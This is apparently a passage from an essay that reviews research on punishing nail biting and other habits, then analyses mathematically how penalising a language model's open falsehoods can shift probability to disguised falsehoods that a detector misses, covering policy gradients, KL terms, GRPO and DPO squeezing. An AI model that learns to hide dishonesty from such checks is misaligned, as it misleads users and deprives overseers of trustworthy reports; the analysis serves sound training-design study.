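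The trial has weaknesses. Five people dropped out during treatment and six more before the follow-up. Despite random assignment, the habit reversal group started with nails about 2 millimetres longer, so the analysis had to correct for this. Participants also found habit reversal more acceptable, so they may have had less confidence in the placebo. But the difference in outcome was large, and the independent raters also saw it in the photographs.

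Nail length increased by 19 per cent in Davidson's placebo group but only 3 per cent in Twohig and colleagues'. Davidson's suppressive group gained 16 per cent, so it would probably have looked like a success beside Twohig and colleagues' placebo. Comparing percentages across the trials is crude, since the participants, instructions and starting lengths all differed, but the comparison shows why "no better than placebo" is hard to interpret without knowing what the placebo involved. In one placebo, participants recorded their attention to their nails and were told not to cut them, while in the other they wrote about their feelings.

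In a larger trial in 1980, Azrin, Nunn and Frantz assigned 45 adults to habit reversal and 52 to negative practice, a mildly aversive treatment. Lee and Lipner report that habit reversal reduced biting by 99 per cent and negative practice by 60 per cent. Both figures depend on participants' own counts. People who have just spent weeks trying to stop may undercount, so the ranking of the two treatments is probably more reliable than the percentages.

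The trials therefore support only a narrow part of the popular claim. In the two that compared aversive treatment with a placebo or simple attention, adults who wanted to stop biting their nails did no better with the aversive treatment. The trials were too small to show that the treatments were equally good. Davidson's suppressive group also did better than no treatment at first, and bitter substances later did better than self-monitoring. These results don't justify the statement in Ghanizadeh's abstract that "Punishment is not effective". Aversive treatment has helped some adults, but nobody has shown that the unpleasantness was the reason, and habit reversal has better evidence behind it.

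### Whether any trial found more biting

None of these trials found that aversive treatment increased nail biting on average. In Davidson's trial, the suppressive group's unadjusted score for reported biting fell from 2.4 to 1.6 during treatment and had risen to 2.1 four months later. The students who used bitter polish in Koritzky and Yechiam's trial reported about 15 bites a day at the start, one at the end of the programme and four at the five-month follow-up. In the trial by Azrin and colleagues, even the less successful treatment cut reported biting by more than half.

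The strongest hint of harm comes from an experiment that Davidson and Denney published in 1976. They gave some nail biters neutral information about nails and others the same information with aversive imagery. According to Davidson's thesis, the imagery made the information less effective. Davidson saw the same pattern in the later trial, where the group that received both packages had slightly shorter nails than the group that received nail care alone. That difference adds little evidence, because it was less than 0.2 millimetres and not statistically significant. The 1976 result suggests that an aversive element can weaken a treatment, but it doesn't show that it makes people bite more than they did before.

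Averages could hide some harm. If punishment made two people in a group of ten bite more and eight bite less, the group's average could still improve. People who got worse may also have been more likely to drop out, and a quarter of the students with bitter polish did drop out. The trials measured nails, the skin around them and reported nail biting, so they could reasonably test whether nail biting increased but could easily have missed another habit taking its place.

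These trials also can't test the usual warning that punishing children for nail biting can make the problem worse, because the participants were adult volunteers who mostly administered the unpleasant treatment themselves. GoodRx, an American health-information company, tells the public that research suggests the warning is right, and it recommends bitter polish for children as a reminder, not a punishment. No trial in Williams's table compared punished children with unpunished ones, and Lee and Lipner give no trial results for their own advice against aversive treatment in young children.

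Researchers have since tested other treatments in trials with children. Ghanizadeh, Bazrafshan and colleagues (2013), in *Habit Reversal versus Object Manipulation Training for Treating Nail Biting*, assigned 91 children and adolescents to habit reversal, to handling objects or to a control group. Lesinskiene and colleagues report that after three months nails had grown significantly more in both treatment groups than in the control group, and most with habit reversal. Rashwan and colleagues (2025) studied 135 children aged 6 to 18, comparing routine health education with sessions meant to build knowledge and confidence. The study's registry entry, Veeva's *Effect of Empowerment Program on Children's Knowledge, Attitude, Self-Efficacy*, describes the assignment as random in one place and non-randomised in another. Neither study had a group that received punishment.

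Recent research with adults has also turned to teaching replacements. Moritz, Penney and colleagues (2022), in *Habit Reversal Training and Variants of Decoupling*, gave people with nail biting and similar habits self-help manuals, including one on habit reversal and one on decoupling, in which the person starts the usual movement and then diverts the hand elsewhere. In a later trial with 268 people, Moritz tested habit replacement against a waiting list. KTVZ, an American television station, reported that 54 per cent of those who received the manual had improved after six weeks, compared with 20 per cent of those still waiting, and that nail biters seemed to benefit more than others.

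Investigators could test the warning about children without asking anyone to punish a child. Many parents already scold their children for nail biting, so a trial could help a random half of those parents stop scolding, then measure all the children's nails a few months later. If scolding increases biting, the children whose parents were helped to stop should have longer nails.

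## Single-case and laboratory studies of what replaces a punished behaviour

Two small studies recorded what happened beyond the habit or the nails that a treatment had protected, and their results point in opposite directions.

Chandler (1986), in *A Comparison of Positive and Negative Reinforcement of Fingernail Biting*, worked for ten weeks with a 54-year-old woman who spent a lot of time on her make-up and hair but often tried to hide her hands. In one condition, she earned tokens towards "something to make her pretty" by not biting her nails. (In the abstract, she earns them for biting more, which must be a mistake.) In the other, she had to wear nail polish in a shade that drew attention to her nails, and she could get rid of it by not biting. Her nails grew enough to meet the target in all five token phases but in only three of the five polish phases. During the polish phases, her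 biting also moved to the fourth digit of each hand, which did not happen during the token phases.

Chandler had planned the polish as negative reinforcement, with escape from it as the reward, but took the shift between fingers as a sign that it was also suppressing the biting as a punishment would. Most therapists would say the woman still had the same habit, since she was still biting her nails, but someone who measured only the other eight nails could have recorded a success. The study covers only one woman, and she showed little interest at first in working to avoid the polish, so part of the difference may come from how hard she tried.

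Friman and Hove (1987), in *Apparent covariation between child habit disorders*, treated two children who sucked their thumbs and habitually pulled their hair. They used an unpleasant taste to stop the thumb sucking and did not treat the hair pulling, yet both habits disappeared. They had no comparison group, so they compared each child's behaviour with and without the treatment. They observed the two children for different periods before starting treatment, and later withdrew it for a time to see whether the habits would return. If a habit comes and goes with the treatment, coincidence is an unlikely explanation.

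*Childhood trichotillomania treated indirectly by punishing thumb sucking* (1988) suggests why improvement in one habit might spread to another. It describes a three-year-old whose hair pulling began a chain of actions that ended in thumb sucking. The parents put a bad-tasting substance on the child's thumb. Both habits quickly stopped, and the child was still free of both 40 months later. If thumb sucking was what made the sequence enjoyable, the bad taste removed the reason to start it.

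This may also explain why Chandler's result was different. Nails on different fingers are alternatives, so a person who stops biting one can bite another. Hair pulling and thumb sucking were steps in a single routine, at least for the three-year-old, so they stopped together. But the published cases probably exaggerate how often improvement spreads, because a therapist who stopped a child's thumb sucking and saw no change in the hair pulling would have had less reason to write a paper.

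### Symptom substitution and Tinling's vacuum

The worry that a suppressed habit will reappear as something else is much older than these cases. In psychodynamic theory, which descends from Freud, a symptom expresses an unconscious conflict. If a therapist removes the symptom without resolving the conflict, the theory predicts that another symptom will develop. Psychologists call this symptom substitution. Behaviour therapists regard a habit as learned, so they see no hidden conflict that would produce another symptom.

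Tryon (2008), in *Whatever happened to symptom substitution?*, describes symptom substitution as a major scientific and clinical question of about half a century earlier, which psychologists "abandoned rather than answered". If the theory were right, therapies that focus on symptoms would bring patients only temporary relief, as Psyciencia's *¿Qué sucede cuando un síntoma deja de estar presente* points out. The article, which adapts Tryon's argument, says investigators can settle the matter by checking whether new symptoms appear.

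The theory of symptom substitution is hard to test because it doesn't specify which symptom will appear or when. If a former nail biter develops headaches two years after therapy, a supporter of the theory can call them a substitute. If nothing develops, the supporter can say that two years was too short. A fair test would have to name the possible substitutes in advance.

In his 1982 reply, Alan Kazdin treated the problem as part of a broader one, which he called response covariation. People's behaviours tend to change in clusters, so treating one can alter others, for better or worse. On this view, the results of Chandler and of Friman and Hove are both examples of response covariation, and neither has to be explained by an unconscious conflict.

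Symptom substitution is also a poor argument against punishment in particular. Habit reversal and bitter polish both leave the unconscious conflict unresolved, so the theory predicts substitutes after either. *Clinical characteristics of natural recovery in trichotillomania and skin picking disorder* (2025) raises a similar concern about habit reversal, suggesting that people may replace hair pulling or skin picking with another harmful habit if therapy doesn't address the underlying factors. It recommends adding other psychotherapies, but gives no evidence that habit reversal causes such replacements.

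Davidson's thesis, *Positive and Negative Behavioral Approaches Used in the Treatment of Nail-Biting*, reports a different argument, which Tinling made in 1972 specifically against aversive therapies. Tinling called suppression "training in nonbehavior" and argued that it leaves a vacuum, which the same behaviour will probably fill unless the therapist teaches an alternative. This differs from symptom substitution, which predicts that a new problem will appear.

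Davidson speculated that Tinling's vacuum might explain the frequent relapses in five earlier reports on nail biting, all of which had used aversive techniques. Those reports were anecdotal, however, and people relapse after treatment for many habits. Davidson notes in the introduction that smokers who cut down during treatment rarely keep it up for more than three months. Blaming the aversive techniques would require evidence that people relapse less after other treatments, and Davidson's trial was too small to show whether they do.

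### What animals do instead

In a laboratory, an experimenter can record what an animal does instead of the punished behaviour. Philip Dunham argued in 1971 that punishment researchers should do this routinely. He also proposed that an animal punished with shocks will do more of whatever it tends to be doing when no shock arrives. If this applies to people, Nora might take up a harmless replacement, such as knitting, or a harmful one, such as chewing her cheek, depending on what is available.

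Azevedo (2018), in *Efeitos da punição de uma resposta alternativa na ressurgência*, showed that punishing one behaviour can bring back another. Rats first learned a response that earned food. Azevedo then rewarded a different response instead, so the rats switched. In the last phase, the new response still earned food but was also punished. The old response still earned nothing, so the rats had no obvious reason to return to it.

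Many rats returned to the old response anyway. With electric shocks fixed at 0.6 milliamperes, the old response became more frequent again in three of six rats. In a second experiment, the shocks rose day by day from 0.25 to 0.75 milliamperes, and the old response returned in all six rats, as it did both times Azevedo repeated the procedure. The third experiment replaced the shocks with timeouts that lengthened from 5 to 50 seconds, and the old response returned in only one of six rats. The type of punishment therefore made a large difference. It is less clear whether increasing the shocks gradually mattered, because they also reached a higher strength than in the first experiment.

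Behaviour analysts call this return of an old behaviour resurgence. They usually produce it by stopping rewards for the replacement behaviour, and they study it because many therapies teach such replacements. Azevedo's results suggest that punishing the replacement can have a similar effect. If a therapist has taught a child to squeeze a rubber ball instead of biting, scolding the child for playing with the ball might bring back the biting. The experiments don't show how much biting to expect, because any increase over the previous phase counts as resurgence, even if the behaviour stays well below its original level.

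A punished habit is not always replaced by another. Behaviorist Book Club, a website that summarises research for behaviour analysts, describes a monkey that almost entirely stopped sucking its toes as soon as experimenters began punishing the habit. The habit remained rare after the punishment ended, and the monkey did not switch to other ways of soothing itself. However, a single case is little evidence of how often replacement happens.

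An alternative source of reward can also make punishment more effective. In *Differential vulnerability to the punishment of cocaine related behaviours*, experimenters punished rats intermittently and unpredictably for seeking or taking cocaine. Giving the rats another action that earned sugar helped them hold back, even when they had a long history of taking cocaine and were punished for seeking it. In an influential 1966 chapter, Nathan Azrin and William Holz had likewise recommended giving the punished individual another way to get a reward.

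A rat in these experiments gets sugar for the alternative behaviour, poking its nose into a hole, but Nora gets nothing comparable from clenching her fist, her competing response in habit reversal. The toys and other items that reduced children's nail biting in Walker's study are closer to the rat's alternative, because the children enjoyed them. The animal evidence supports Tinling's advice to provide an alternative, but it also suggests that the alternative should be rewarding.

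### When the punishment stops

Psychologists' belief that punishment, unlike reward, has only indirect and temporary effects goes back largely to experiments that William Estes published in 1944. Earlier researchers had mostly used mild punishments, such as B. F. Skinner's lever that slapped a rat's paw, but Estes used electric shock. Shahan, Sutton and colleagues recount in *Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment* (2023) that Estes added shocks to extinction, so that a response that no longer earned food now also brought pain. The animals stopped responding sooner than with extinction alone, but their responding increased again when the shocks ended.

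Azrin and Holz offered another explanation in 1966. In Estes's procedure, the animals received shocks only while food was unavailable, so they could have treated the shock as a signal that responding would earn nothing. That signal disappeared when the shocks stopped, which may be why the animals tried again. Shahan and colleagues tested this idea. According to Behaviorist Book Club, only one small group behaved as if the shock were a signal, which favours the simpler explanation that shocks suppress behaviour because they are unpleasant.

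A behaviour can also return after extinction without any punishment, so its return after punishment doesn't show that punishment is an unusually weak treatment. *A comparison of renewal, spontaneous recovery, and reacquisition after punishment and extinction* (2023) tested both methods in rats that had learned to press a lever for food in one chamber. In a second chamber, pressing still earned food for 12 rats but also brought occasional shocks, while for eight others it stopped earning food. Both groups pressed much less. The experimenters then tested the rats in both chambers without food or shocks. Both groups pressed more in the first chamber than in the second, and the difference was similar in the two groups.

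Another 12 rats continued to earn food and received the same shocks at the same moments as the punished rats, whatever they were doing. By the fourth session they were pressing about as often as before the shocks began, so the lasting suppression in the punished rats depended on the shocks following the behaviour. If the same is true of children, scolding a child for each bite has at least some chance of reducing the biting, while scolding at random will mostly upset the child.

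In a second experiment in the same paper, rats had a week's break after either punishment or extinction, and both groups then resumed pressing to a similar degree. The groups differed only in a third experiment, in which pressing earned food again and brought no shocks. Rats that had gone through extinction returned to pressing faster than they had first learned it, while punished rats took about as long as the first time. The experimenters proposed that punished rats had learned to hold back while food was available, so the return to ordinary training was less of a change for them.

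This third experiment most resembles what happens when Nora stops using her bitter polish. Biting brought relief throughout the treatment, and it still does, now without the taste. On this evidence she might well start biting again, but perhaps more slowly than if biting had stopped bringing relief for a while and then started to again.

How long suppression lasts also depends heavily on how severe the punishment is. Solomon (1964) described how shocks of about 0.1 to 4 milliamperes affect animals. The weakest shocks may act only as a cue, or even as a reward. Stronger ones suppress the behaviour temporarily, and still stronger ones suppress it partly or completely, without full recovery. In an experiment by Howard Rachlin, summarised by Behaviorist Book Club, pigeons given mild shocks for pecking returned to their full rate while the shocks continued. By contrast, the rats in *Punishment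 Inhibits an Instrumental Response in Hooded Rats* (1962) stopped pressing a bar for food and did not resume for two weeks. Only one of four started again after going unfed for 47 and then 71 hours.

The claim that punishment has only temporary effects is therefore too broad. Epstein (1985), in *Positive Side Effects of Reinforcement*, also points out that the claim often rests on an unfair comparison, because the effect of a single punishment may be brief, but so is the effect of a single reward. Still, the claim may be roughly right for nail biting, because bitter polish and mild scolding are probably nearer the weak end of Solomon's scale, and nobody should use severe punishment to treat a child's habit.

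### Where the punishment does not reach

Animals and children can also learn when punishment applies and limit the punished behaviour only at those times. Dinsmoor (1952), in *A discrimination based on punishment*, gave 12 rats a shock for every lever press during alternate five-minute periods. Eight had a light that showed when pressing was safe, and they pressed at different rates in the safe and punished periods. The other four stayed in darkness but also behaved differently in the two periods, which Dinsmoor had not expected. Presumably, they could tell from a shock that a punished period had begun.

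In 1962 Donald Baer showed cartoons to a five-year-old boy who sucked his thumb. During every other cartoon, Baer turned the picture off whenever the boy's thumb was in his mouth. According to the abstract, reprinted by Behaviorist Book Club, thumb sucking weakened during those cartoons but promptly recovered during the uninterrupted ones. As with the students in Williams and colleagues' reprimand setting, someone who applied the punishment and saw only the punished periods would underestimate the habit, whether or not the boy meant to hide it.

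Behaviour can even become more frequent than before in periods when it isn't punished, an effect called punishment contrast. In *A facilitative effect of punishment on unpunished behavior* (Brethower and Reynolds, 1962), pigeons pecked a key for food. Pecking brought shocks under one condition but not under another, and it increased in the condition without shocks. *Punishment contrast during free-operant avoidance* (1972) describes a similar increase in pigeons that pecked to postpone a stronger shock instead of to earn food.

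This suggests a way punishment could make nail biting worse without involving attention or distress. A girl whose parents scold her for biting at dinner might bite more in her bedroom than she did before the scolding. But the pigeons were pecking for food or to postpone a shock, and nail biters usually have neither reason. Even if the effect occurs in people, the habit would get worse overall only if the extra biting in the bedroom exceeded the reduction at dinner.

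### How strong the evidence for side effects is

Murray Sidman's book *Coercion and Its Fallout* argues against punishment in general, based on effects like these. Sidman argued that suppression is temporary and that punished individuals learn to escape or avoid whoever punishes them. They may also become aggressive or resist control, and neutral things associated with the punishment can become punishing themselves.

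Fontes and Shahan (2021), in *Punishment and its putative fallout*, compared these concerns with the available data. They consider the concerns reasonable but find little strong evidence that such effects always occur, last a long time or are specific to punishment. Fontes doesn't doubt that side effects exist, having written the thesis on resurgence under the name Azevedo. Resurgence in that thesis was much rarer with timeouts than with shocks, which illustrates the paper's conclusion.

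The lack of strong evidence for side effects doesn't show that punishment is safe. Fontes and Shahan call for more research and for theories that predict when side effects will occur and how long they will last. The animal experiments so far show that displacement and recovery can follow punishment, but they give no reliable way to predict whether either will happen to a particular nail biter.

### Lying to avoid punishment

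People, unlike rats, can also conceal their behaviour by lying about it. In 2011 Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee published a comparison of three- and four-year-olds at two West African schools. According to the University of Toronto's *Harsh discipline fosters dishonesty in young children* (2011), the children lived in the same neighbourhood, but teachers at one school hit children even for small offences, while the other school relied on milder measures such as scolding and time-outs.

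The researchers told each child not to look at a toy, left the room, and later asked whether the child had looked. Among the children who had, 94 per cent of those from the punitive school lied, compared with just over half of those from the other school, according to Carol Church, who writes about family life for the University of Florida. The children from the punitive school were also better at keeping up the lie. The researchers suggested that these children had learned to fear being hit and so had a reason to lie well. Church adds that they may also have felt lying was justified.

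Nail biting is harder to lie about, because a parent can look at the child's nails. Occasional thumb sucking or hair pulling may leave less obvious traces, so a parent who relies on asking might be more easily misled.

Talwar and Lee's comparison is a natural experiment, meaning that they studied an existing difference instead of assigning children to schools at random. Church describes the schools as similar apart from their discipline, but families may have differed in ways that affected both their choice of school and their children's honesty. For example, parents who choose a strict school might also punish more harshly at home. With only one school of each kind, the effect of discipline is also difficult to separate from that of particular teachers or classmates.

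The results also cover only lying about a single forbidden look, so they don't show whether children at the punitive school broke more rules overall or hid more of what they did in everyday life. The other school also punished children, though more mildly, so the study compares harsher with milder punishment and can't show what would happen without any.

A later experiment by Talwar and colleagues avoided the problem of school choice by varying what the researchers told the children. According to McGill University's *Punishing kids for lying just doesn't work* (2014), the researchers told each child not to look at a toy behind them, then left the child alone for a minute and filmed the room with a hidden camera. In all, 251 children (67.5 per cent) looked. Children were more likely to tell the truth to please an adult or because they thought it was right than when they feared punishment.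 This makes it more plausible that fear contributed to the lying at the punitive school, though being told about a possible punishment is very different from attending a school where teachers hit children.

Warning children about the consequences of lying may not help much either. In *The Influence of Different Types of Moral Stories on Honest Behaviour* (2025), a field experiment with children aged 7 to 11, stories about the benefits of honesty made children more honest overall, though not at age 11. Stories about the bad consequences of lying had no significant effect at any age. However, the children in the experiment only heard about these consequences and didn't face them themselves.

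## The mathematics of penalising a model's output

A language model responds to every prompt, and even a refusal or an empty reply is one of its possible outputs. If a penalty makes one output less likely, the others together must become more likely by the same amount. A rat that stops pressing a lever, by contrast, can sit still, so an experimenter has to watch to find out whether anything replaces the pressing. For a language model, the training formulas help predict which outputs will become more likely.

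Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it has checked a calculation, and it hasn't. Before any penalty, the chatbot tells an open falsehood with probability 0.5, claiming that it did check. With probability 0.3, it tells a disguised falsehood, such as "the figures hold up under checking", which is harder for a detector to catch. With probability 0.2, it admits that it didn't check.

### Why the other outputs gain

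The model first computes a number for each output, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities of all the outputs share the same denominator, which makes them sum to one. Lowering one logit while the others stay the same shrinks the denominator, so every other probability rises.

Training also changes the other logits. Its aim is to raise the average score, $\bar r = \sum_j p_j r_j$, where $r_j$ is the score of output $j$. The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model raises this average fastest. For the logits it gives

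$$\Delta z_i = \eta\, p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, derive the change that each scored output causes separately, and adding these changes together gives this rule. An output's logit rises if its score is above the current average, and it moves further if the model already produces that output often.

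Suppose the developer subtracts one point for the open falsehood and leaves the other scores at zero. The average score is then −0.5. The disguised falsehood's score of zero is above this average, so its logit rises. The table shows this case and two others, with a learning rate of 1.

| Output | Starting probability | Penalise the open falsehood | Also reward honesty | Penalise both falsehoods, reward nothing |
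|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open falsehood | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Disguised falsehood | 0.3 | +0.15 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Honest answer | 0.2 | +0.10 | +0.26 | +0.16 |

These are changes in logits, not probabilities. After one step of the first scheme, the probabilities are about 41, 36 and 23 per cent. The disguised falsehood gains more than the honest answer only because it was more likely to begin with.

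Rewarding honesty as well gives the honest answer the largest gain, but the disguised falsehood also gains at first because the average score is −0.3. It keeps gaining until the honest answer is as common as the open falsehood, which brings the average to zero. After that, the disguised falsehood declines. Only the third scheme lowers the disguised falsehood's logit from the start, and it requires the developer to be able to recognise that falsehood.

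The difference between the first scheme and the others grows with repetition. If the developer keeps penalising only the open falsehood, in many small steps, the disguised falsehood's lead over the honest answer keeps growing, because the more likely output gains more each time. The honest answer's probability rises to about 28 per cent and then falls. When the open falsehood reaches 1 per cent, the disguised falsehood is at 82 per cent and the honest answer is at 17 per cent, lower than before the penalty.

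*Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves a related result for tokens, the words or pieces of words that make up a model's text. When a few tokens have nearly all the probability, penalising one of them shifts most of the probability it loses to the rest of those few.

### Why a score of zero has no special meaning

In the third scheme the scores are −1, −1 and 0. Adding one point to each gives 0, 0 and 1, which most people would describe as rewarding honesty and penalising nothing. The average also rises by one point, so $r_i - \bar r$ stays the same for every output. The expected update is therefore unchanged, as it would be if we added any other constant. Whether a score acts as a penalty depends on the other scores, so "punishing falsehood" and "rewarding honesty" can describe the same training.

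Developers use this freedom to subtract a baseline, often the score they expect on that prompt. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that this can make the updates less noisy without changing their average, if the baseline doesn't depend on which output the model produced. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) gives a short proof. The probabilities always sum to one, so their changes sum to zero, and they still sum to zero when multiplied by a constant baseline.

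This equivalence holds for the average update, but real training uses a limited number of sampled outputs, and the update from a single sample depends on where zero is set. Without a baseline, if the scores are −1, 0 and 0, sampling the disguised falsehood changes nothing. If the scores are the equivalent 0, 1 and 1, the same sample makes the disguised falsehood more likely and the honest answer less likely.

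*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) analyses this for a fixed set of options, one of which is best. If the trainer subtracts the current average score from each score, then after some point every sample makes the best option more likely. If the trainer subtracts nothing and at least one worse option has a positive score, some samples keep making the best option less likely however long training runs, but the model still converges on the best option.

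A popular algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline. If every answer is an open falsehood, each scores −1 and the average is also −1, so the model learns nothing from the penalty. *PowerAtlas* (2026) proves this for any group with identical scores and gives the example of a group whose outputs are all malformed.

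### The KL term

When developers add the KL penalty, or KL term, to discourage drift from the starting model, training maximises

$$\sum_i p_i r_i \;-\; \beta \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{p_i^{\text{ref}}}$$

where $p_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the starting probability of output $i$ and $\beta$ sets the strength of the term. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero at the start and has no slope there, so the changes in the table are the same for the first step with or without it.

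The policy that strikes the best balance has a simple form, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out:

$$p_i^{*} = \frac{1}{Z}\; p_i^{\text{ref}}\; e^{r_i/\beta}$$

Here $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. If the developer penalises only the open falsehood, by one point, and sets $\beta$ to 1, the best policy gives the open falsehood 27 per cent of the time, the disguised falsehood 44 per cent and the honest answer 29 per cent. With a weaker KL term, $\beta = 0.2$, the open falsehood falls below 1 per cent, while the disguised falsehood rises to about 60 per cent and the honest answer to about 40 per cent.

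In both cases the disguised falsehood is one and a half times as likely as the honest answer, just as it was at the start. The KL term prevents the compounding that would otherwise reduce the honest answer to 17 per cent. It can't make the honest answer more likely than the disguised falsehood, because the two have the same score.

This protection may also be weak in practice. Zhu and colleagues note that developers who train models to reason often use a very small $\beta$ or drop the term, which can improve performance.

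### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu and colleagues found that penalties can work surprisingly well in mathematics, although the first scheme in the table makes them look like a poor way to teach. They trained the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems, scoring each right answer +1 and each wrong answer −1. In one version they updated the model only on its right answers, and in another only on its wrong ones. They measured the share of test problems that the model solved in a single attempt, and the share that it solved at least once in 256 attempts.

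| Training | Solved in one attempt (%) | Solved within 256 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 |
| Both, with right answers given a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 |

The model that was penalised for wrong answers but never rewarded for right ones improved by 12.5 points on single attempts. It also kept its variety of approaches, whereas the model trained only on right answers became somewhat less able to solve problems over repeated attempts.

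This may happen because, under the update rule, probability taken from a wrong answer goes mainly to the alternatives that were already likely. If the model can already solve a problem some of the time, one of those alternatives is often right. For the chatbot, the most likely alternative to the open falsehood is the disguised one, so the penalty mainly makes the disguised falsehood more likely.

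The experiment also resembles the third scheme more than the first, because the checker penalised every wrong final answer. It therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a detector catches only some falsehoods.

The difference between the two versions is puzzling, however, because scoring right answers 1 and wrong ones 0 differs only by a constant from scoring them 0 and −1, so the expected updates should be identical. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* by changing the baseline in GRPO. With scores of 1 and 0, a baseline of 0 means only right answers affect the model, and a baseline of 1 means only wrong ones do. On science questions, both versions matched standard GRPO on single attempts, whether training used 8 problems or 1,024.

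The single-attempt scores in the mathematics experiment were also close, so the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. The large gap was at 256 attempts. Sampling may explain part of that gap, because rewarding one right answer lowers the probability of every other answer, including right ones that the model didn't produce.

Rahman and colleagues suggest that implementation details may also matter, such as clipping, which limits how far one update can move the model. They always trained on answers from the current model, whereas Zhu and colleagues made several updates from each batch, so some answers came from a slightly older version. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that when the answers come from a different policy and training includes a KL term, the choice of baseline can change the result.

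Training on wrong answers alone is also less reliable than the table suggests. Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline after hundreds of updates, but not when they also gave right answers a small weight. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), Tang, Zhan and colleagues repeated the comparison on three models. Training on only right or only wrong answers helped a model specialised in mathematics, but less than training on both. A second model, when trained only on wrong answers, made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text. Training on either kind of answer alone damaged the third model's reasoning.

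*Mirage or Method?* (2025) also found that results depended on what the model already knew. Penalties alone worked well in subjects where the model was already strong, but rewards alone worked better where it was weak. This fits the update rule, since a weak model has few good alternatives to receive the probability that a penalty removes.

### Direct preference optimisation

Many developers skip the reward model and train on pairs of answers directly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method, usually shortened to DPO. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL term, which one can rearrange to express an output's score in terms of its probabilities:

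$$r_i = \beta \ln\frac{p_i^{*}}{p_i^{\text{ref}}} + \beta \ln Z$$

The Bradley–Terry formula for predicting a rater's choice uses only the difference between two scores, so the awkward term with $Z$ cancels. Substituting the rest gives a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

$$L = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right)$$

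Here $y^+$ is the preferred answer, $y^-$ is the rejected one, $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ give their current and starting probabilities, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Each pair therefore contains something like a reward for the preferred answer and a penalty for the rejected one.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall while both become less likely. Suppose raters prefer the honest answer to the open falsehood, and $\beta$ is 1. The loss starts at 0.69. If the open falsehood fell to 5 per cent, the honest answer fell from 20 to 15 per cent and the disguised falsehood rose to 80 per cent, the loss would still drop to 0.13.

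DPO would not do this if the three logits could change independently. It would raise the honest answer's logit, lower the open falsehood's by the same amount and leave the disguised falsehood's alone, which could only make the honest answer more likely. In real models the preferred answer often becomes less likely, so something the example leaves out must cause the drop.

### The squeezing effect

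This account leaves out length. A real answer consists of many tokens, and the model computes a separate softmax at each position. Once the preferred and rejected answers diverge, the model is continuing two different texts. From then on, training pushes down the rejected answer's tokens without a matching push up on the preferred answer's tokens in the same softmax.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, worked out the effect of penalising an output by itself. In a single softmax, a downward step of size 1 on the output's log-probability lowers its logit by $1 - p_i$, where $p_i$ is its probability, and raises every other output's logit by that other output's probability, $p_j$. The policy gradient multiplies an output's update by its probability, so penalising something the model almost never produces has almost no effect. DPO lacks this safeguard, and developers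 often use it with answers written by people or other models, to which the model being trained may assign very low probability.

When the open falsehood was down to 1 per cent, the disguised falsehood was at 82 per cent and the honest answer at 17. From there, one such push on the open falsehood would raise the disguised falsehood to about 90 per cent and cut the honest answer to about 10. With the same step size, the policy gradient would change the logits only a hundredth as much.

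Ren and Sutherland prove that penalising an output always makes it less likely and always makes the most likely of the other outputs more likely. The remaining outputs tend to become less likely, especially when the penalised output was already unlikely or when one output has most of the probability. They call this the squeezing effect.

They tested this on several small language models, using 5,000 examples from each of two collections of human or AI preferences. During DPO, they tracked the log-probability of various answers, which is closer to zero for likelier text. The preferred answers, the rejected answers and rephrased versions of both all became less likely. Probability had shifted towards the token the model considered most likely at each position. The log-probability of these tokens, added up over an answer, rose from −113 to −63. The likeliest tokens don't necessarily make a good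 answer, and the researchers suggest that this concentration could explain why some models repeat phrases after such training.

Their remedy was to train the model on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones before starting DPO. This raises the probability of the rejected answers, which weakens the squeezing. Before DPO, the model did slightly worse than one prepared in the usual way. After four passes through the data with DPO, ChatGPT chose its answers 69 per cent of the time and Claude 60 per cent.

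Tang and colleagues saw a matching pattern in reinforcement learning. The model's output became less varied when they strengthened the penalty on unlikely tokens, and more varied when they strengthened it on likely tokens. *SPS* (2026) extends the mathematical argument from single tokens to whole answers.

### Shared weights

A real model computes all its logits from the same weights, for every prompt, so an update aimed at one output also moves others. This is the most important thing the three-output example leaves out.

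Penalising one answer can help the developer by making similar answers less likely too. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, rephrased versions of the rejected answers became less likely, and declined faster than rephrased versions of the preferred ones, although the model had trained on neither set of rephrasings. If the model internally represents a disguised falsehood and an open one similarly enough, penalising the open one could make both rarer, contrary to the table.

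Shared weights can also move probability to a worse answer. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied cases in which DPO reduces its loss but the preferred answers become less likely, which they call likelihood displacement. The probability may go to an equally good answer, such as "yes" instead of "Yes", so likelihood displacement is not the same as displacement of an unwanted behaviour. Razin and colleagues call it catastrophic when the probability goes to a much worse answer.

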